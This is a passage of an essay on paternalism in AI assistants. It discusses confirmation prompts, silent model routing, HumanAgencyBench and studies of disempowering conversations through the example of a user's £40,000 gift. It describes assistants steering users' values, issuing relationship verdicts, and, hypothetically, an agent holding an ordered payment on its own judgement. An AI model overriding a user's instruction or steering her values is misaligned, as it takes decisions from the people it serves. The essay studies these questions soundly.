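A break reminder is a message suggesting that the user pause during a long session. Tiredness can make a choice less voluntary, so a reminder can serve a soft paternalist purpose. But a timer can't distinguish an exhausted user from an alert one who is enjoying herself. If the developer means to get the alert user to stop for her own good, the reminder is hard paternalism, though a trivial case if she can dismiss it with one tap. It would become coercive if the app locked her out for an hour.

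A timer would also show Mara the reminder after the same number of minutes whether she was reading about the movement or looking at kitchens. If the developer made reminders more frequent when she read about the movement, the reminders would fail the symmetry test even though each one was easy to dismiss.

Asking users to confirm an important action is harder to classify, because it can have several purposes. In September 2025 OpenAI added two principles for agents to its Model Spec. An agent should act only within a scope that the user has explicitly or implicitly agreed to, including the permitted actions and costs. It should also minimise irreversible actions and disclose them.

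Suppose Mara tells her agent to "sort out my finances", and its plan includes giving £40,000 to the movement. The agent has to ask her first because she never agreed to the gift. It would have to ask even if the gift could not harm her, so the question isn't paternalistic. If she has explicitly ordered the gift, it is clearly within her instructions. Warning her that the money can't be recovered is then soft paternalism, because it guards against a factual mistake. It is also libertarian paternalism if answering "yes" is enough to send the payment.

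This kind of confirmation prompt depends on the action rather than the person's history, so the same prompt should appear before Mara locks £40,000 into a pension. That makes it a better model for a payment agent than a comparison of her values, provided that it appears rarely enough for her to keep reading it. The preference for reversible actions also has limits, because although the agent may suggest paying in four instalments, making that change without asking would replace the gift she ordered with a different one.

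Declining to make a user's decision can be paternalistic, depending on why the assistant declines. Mara asks, "Should I give them the money? I'll do whatever you say", and the assistant sets out some considerations and tells her that the decision is hers. If it knows too little about her life to give a sensible answer, it is only being honest about its limits. But if its developer thinks that Mara would benefit from deciding for herself, the assistant is withholding an answer for her own good, much as in Shiffrin's example of refusing to put up someone's shelves so that he will learn carpentry. Mara can easily get around this by asking her sister instead.

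Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) argue in *Positive Alignment* that developers should build AI that actively supports human flourishing, but they recognise that this can become paternalism if a system pushes users towards a narrow set of hidden values. To tell acceptable cases from unacceptable ones, they contrast "consented guidance", in which users authorise a system to help align their immediate actions with their higher-order goals, with "technocratic imposition", in which somebody else sets those goals. They also accept that some people will want a system that simply follows instructions.

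On this view, users who asked an assistant to coach them can't complain when it answers a question with a question, but users who only wanted an opinion can. Accepting the general terms of service doesn't count as asking for coaching.

Developers could combine these practices inconsistently. If an assistant tells Mara on Monday that only she can decide about the gift, and on Tuesday holds the payment because it doubts her decision, the developer has to explain why the assistant delayed a decision it had left to her. A message from Mara on Tuesday saying that a recruiter was standing over her could justify the hold. A new ranking of her priorities would not, because the assistant had asked her to reach one.

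### Switching models without an announcement

Users can see these practices, but in the autumn of 2025 OpenAI was also using a less visible one. ChatGPT had a router, software that chose which model would answer a message. OpenAI used it to send sensitive parts of conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to reasoning models, which work through a problem at more length before replying.

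On 3 October 2025 OpenAI announced that it would send these conversations to a faster model, GPT-5 Instant, because an update had made it just as good at handling them. This applied to people who let ChatGPT choose the model and to people who had selected a non-reasoning model themselves. ChatGPT would tell users which model was active when they asked. OpenAI retired GPT-5 Instant from ChatGPT in February 2026, so the arrangement no longer exists in that form.

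The router is a useful case for deciding whether a check can respect people's autonomy if they don't know about it, although it did not check anyone's values or refuse any instructions.

There are reasons not to tell users when a sensitive message is sent to a different model. Someone who has just typed something she has never told anyone might not want to read "We have detected signs of distress." A receptionist who hears a caller crying may put her through to the most experienced nurse without explaining why, and few callers would object. Users on the automatic setting had also left the choice of model to OpenAI, so when the router chose one for a sensitive message, it was doing what they had asked.

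That defence doesn't work for a user who had picked a model by name, because OpenAI replaced her choice based on how her messages looked. If her judgement was disturbed, the replacement might count as soft paternalism. If she was writing a sad short story, it overrode a fully voluntary, though minor, choice. She could find out by asking, but she would first have to suspect that something had changed, so her failure to ask isn't consent. Mara is in a similar position in version B before she sees the message about the hold.

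A line under the reply could have named the model and offered a way back to the one the user had selected. This would have let her object without an awkward message about distress, so the case for switching models without notice seems weak for anyone who had chosen one.

Complaints are a poor guide to whether users accept a switch like this. People who don't notice it can't complain, and people who do may object more to the new model's tone than to being switched. A developer could tell a randomly chosen half of the affected users about each switch, offer to switch them back, and count how many agree. If most do, the users who weren't told would probably have refused the switch too, given the choice.

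### Testing assistants on invented users

*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) measures how assistants treat people's decisions and values. It tests 25 language models on six behaviours that the researchers think support human agency, which they define as a person's capacity to willfully shape the future by acting. Language models wrote messages from invented users, screened them for quality to produce a final set of 3,000, and scored the replies. Each reply starts with ten points and loses some for each listed fault, such as seven for giving the full solution to a student who asked only for guidance. To check the scoring, the researchers compared four leading models as judges and had 468 people score some of the replies.

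Two of the six behaviours are directly relevant to Mara. In tests of "Defer Important Decisions", the user asks the model to make a major life decision, such as whether to quit a job, and says he will act on the reply. In early trials the models consistently left the decision to the user, so the researchers added arguments for why the model should decide, such as the user's stress. The scores therefore reflect how a model responds when a user presses it to decide.

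In tests of "Avoid Value Manipulation", the user must choose between a highly unconventional value they hold and an ordinary benefit such as money. One example is a fondness for palindromes, which might lead someone to turn down a better-paid job because the other job's office is at number 1221. A model does well if it accepts the value and helps on that basis, and badly if it steers the user towards the money. The researchers chose strange but harmless values so that the models' safety rules wouldn't affect the results.

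A soft paternalist should agree with this way of scoring, because nothing in the message suggests pressure, haste or a factual mistake.

Sturgeon and colleagues found low to moderate support for agency overall, with large differences between developers and behaviours. Anthropic's models did best overall but worst at avoiding value manipulation. So an assistant can be good at most of these behaviours and still push people towards conventional choices. Such an assistant might insist that the decision is Mara's and then write four paragraphs about the advantages of owning a house.

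The scores don't show how an assistant would treat a change of values, because each invented user sends only one message and has no history. To find out, researchers could add an earlier conversation in which the user held the opposite view. They could test the change in both directions, with one user taking up palindromes and another giving them up for money. A model that questioned only the first user would fail the symmetry test.

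Sturgeon and colleagues don't want their scores used to rank models, because people disagree about what supports agency. They accept, for instance, that an experienced user may prefer an immediate guess to a clarifying question. They also found that models picked multiple-choice answers inconsistent with what they wrote when they could answer freely. Asking an agent what it would do with Mara's £40,000 therefore can't replace testing it with an instruction and a test account.

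### What happens in real conversations

Tests with invented users can't measure how often such problems arise. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude for ones that could distort people's beliefs, or lead them to hand over their moral judgements or act against their own values. The researchers used software designed to protect users' privacy, and two of the four work at Anthropic.

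The severe forms were rare. Severe potential for distorted beliefs, the most common of the three, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. Severe vulnerability, which the researchers treat as a risk factor for harm rather than harm itself, appeared in about one in 300. Potential harm was more common in conversations about relationships, lifestyle and health.

As with the involuntary gifts, these cases are so rare that a detector would raise many false alarms. Even if it caught 80% of severely vulnerable users and wrongly flagged just 5% of the rest, only about one flag in twenty would be correct. That may be acceptable if a flag leads to a kinder reply, but it would be a poor basis for putting a hold on anyone's savings.

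In some of the worrying conversations, the assistant called a partner or relative "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told the user what to do about the relationship, without helping the user work out what they valued. In others, it wrote whole romantic messages, with emojis and instructions on when to send them, and people appeared to use them word for word. Some later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

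Sharma and colleagues define values as deeper principles that guide a person across many situations, unlike preferences, which apply only in a particular one. This definition might appeal to designers of value-stability checks, because it suggests that a three-week-old enthusiasm may not be a value yet. But the researchers also hold that people have to discover their values for themselves, and that an AI risks disempowering users if it replaces their value judgements with its own, even when it is trying to help. They accept some deference, since adults sometimes choose to let others take charge.

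For privacy reasons, the study examined only single conversations, so it could not compare a user's values in March with her values in October. It therefore gives no estimate of how often users' values change, or of how often a change is a sign of trouble.

Among conversations that users rated, those with moderate or severe potential for harm got a thumbs-up more often than average. Sharma and colleagues suggest that this may be a weakness of short-term ratings, or that people may really want to defer. Either way, training an assistant on ratings may teach it to hand down verdicts, because users reward them. These conversations also became more common in the feedback data between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers can't say why. Different people may have started leaving feedback, or users may have come to trust AI more.

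### What people want from an adviser

Experiments with human advisers suggest why a verdict might be popular. *Decisional autonomy undermines advisees’ judgments of experts in medicine and in life* (Kassirer, Levine and Gaertig, 2020) reports six such experiments, with 3,867 participants in total. In the first, 196 people imagined asking a doctor which of two procedures to have. Every doctor explained that both had risks and could turn out well. Some then recommended one, and others said the choice was the patient's.

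Participants rated doctors who made a recommendation as more competent (5.08 out of 7, against 4.68) and more helpful (4.58 against 4.04) than those who did not, and no less ethical. When 451 people judged advice about medical treatment, retirement plans or a presentation at work, they also found the adviser who made a recommendation more helpful, although competence ratings did not clearly differ for the presentation. In another experiment, people who read about both kinds of doctor side by side chose the one who made a recommendation 67.5% of the time. Yet roughly half of the 127 physicians in a pilot study thought that patients would prefer a doctor who kept her opinion to herself.

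Kassirer and colleagues call a recommendation "paternalistic", but say they don't mean restriction or coercion. A recommendation that somebody has asked for is not paternalism by the definitions used here. The results are a reason for an assistant to answer frankly when Mara asks what it thinks, and then do as she says, but they don't support a hold. The preference also appeared only when people found the decision difficult, and Mara may no longer find hers difficult by the time she orders the payment.

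This is somewhat at odds with how Sturgeon and colleagues score assistants. A reply such as "If I were you, I'd keep the money" might please Mara but lose points for not leaving the decision to her. An assistant can reduce the conflict by presenting its opinion as an opinion and telling her what would change it. If it has no basis for an opinion, a confident recommendation would only make it look more competent than it is.

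*Invisible Paternalism in Agentic IS* (Mihale-Wilson, 2025) reports a field study in which 305 participants considered 23 everyday scenarios where AI assistants took more or less initiative. Participants broadly accepted what Mihale-Wilson calls soft paternalism but consistently resisted assistants that acted entirely on their own. Because the study compares degrees of initiative, "soft" there may mean something closer to Sunstein's sense than to Feinberg's, so the finding does not necessarily support every check whose designers call it soft. Version C can have a soft purpose and still be a check people would resist, since the agent decides alone to keep the money where it is.

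Although participants resisted fully autonomous actions, they also did not always see them as reducing their autonomy. They may have worried about mistakes, or about handing over a task they liked doing. If people can object to an assistant's initiative without thinking it reduces their autonomy, they can presumably also lose some autonomy without objecting. A developer who surveys customers about a hold should therefore ask whether they knew about it and knew how to end it, as well as whether they minded.
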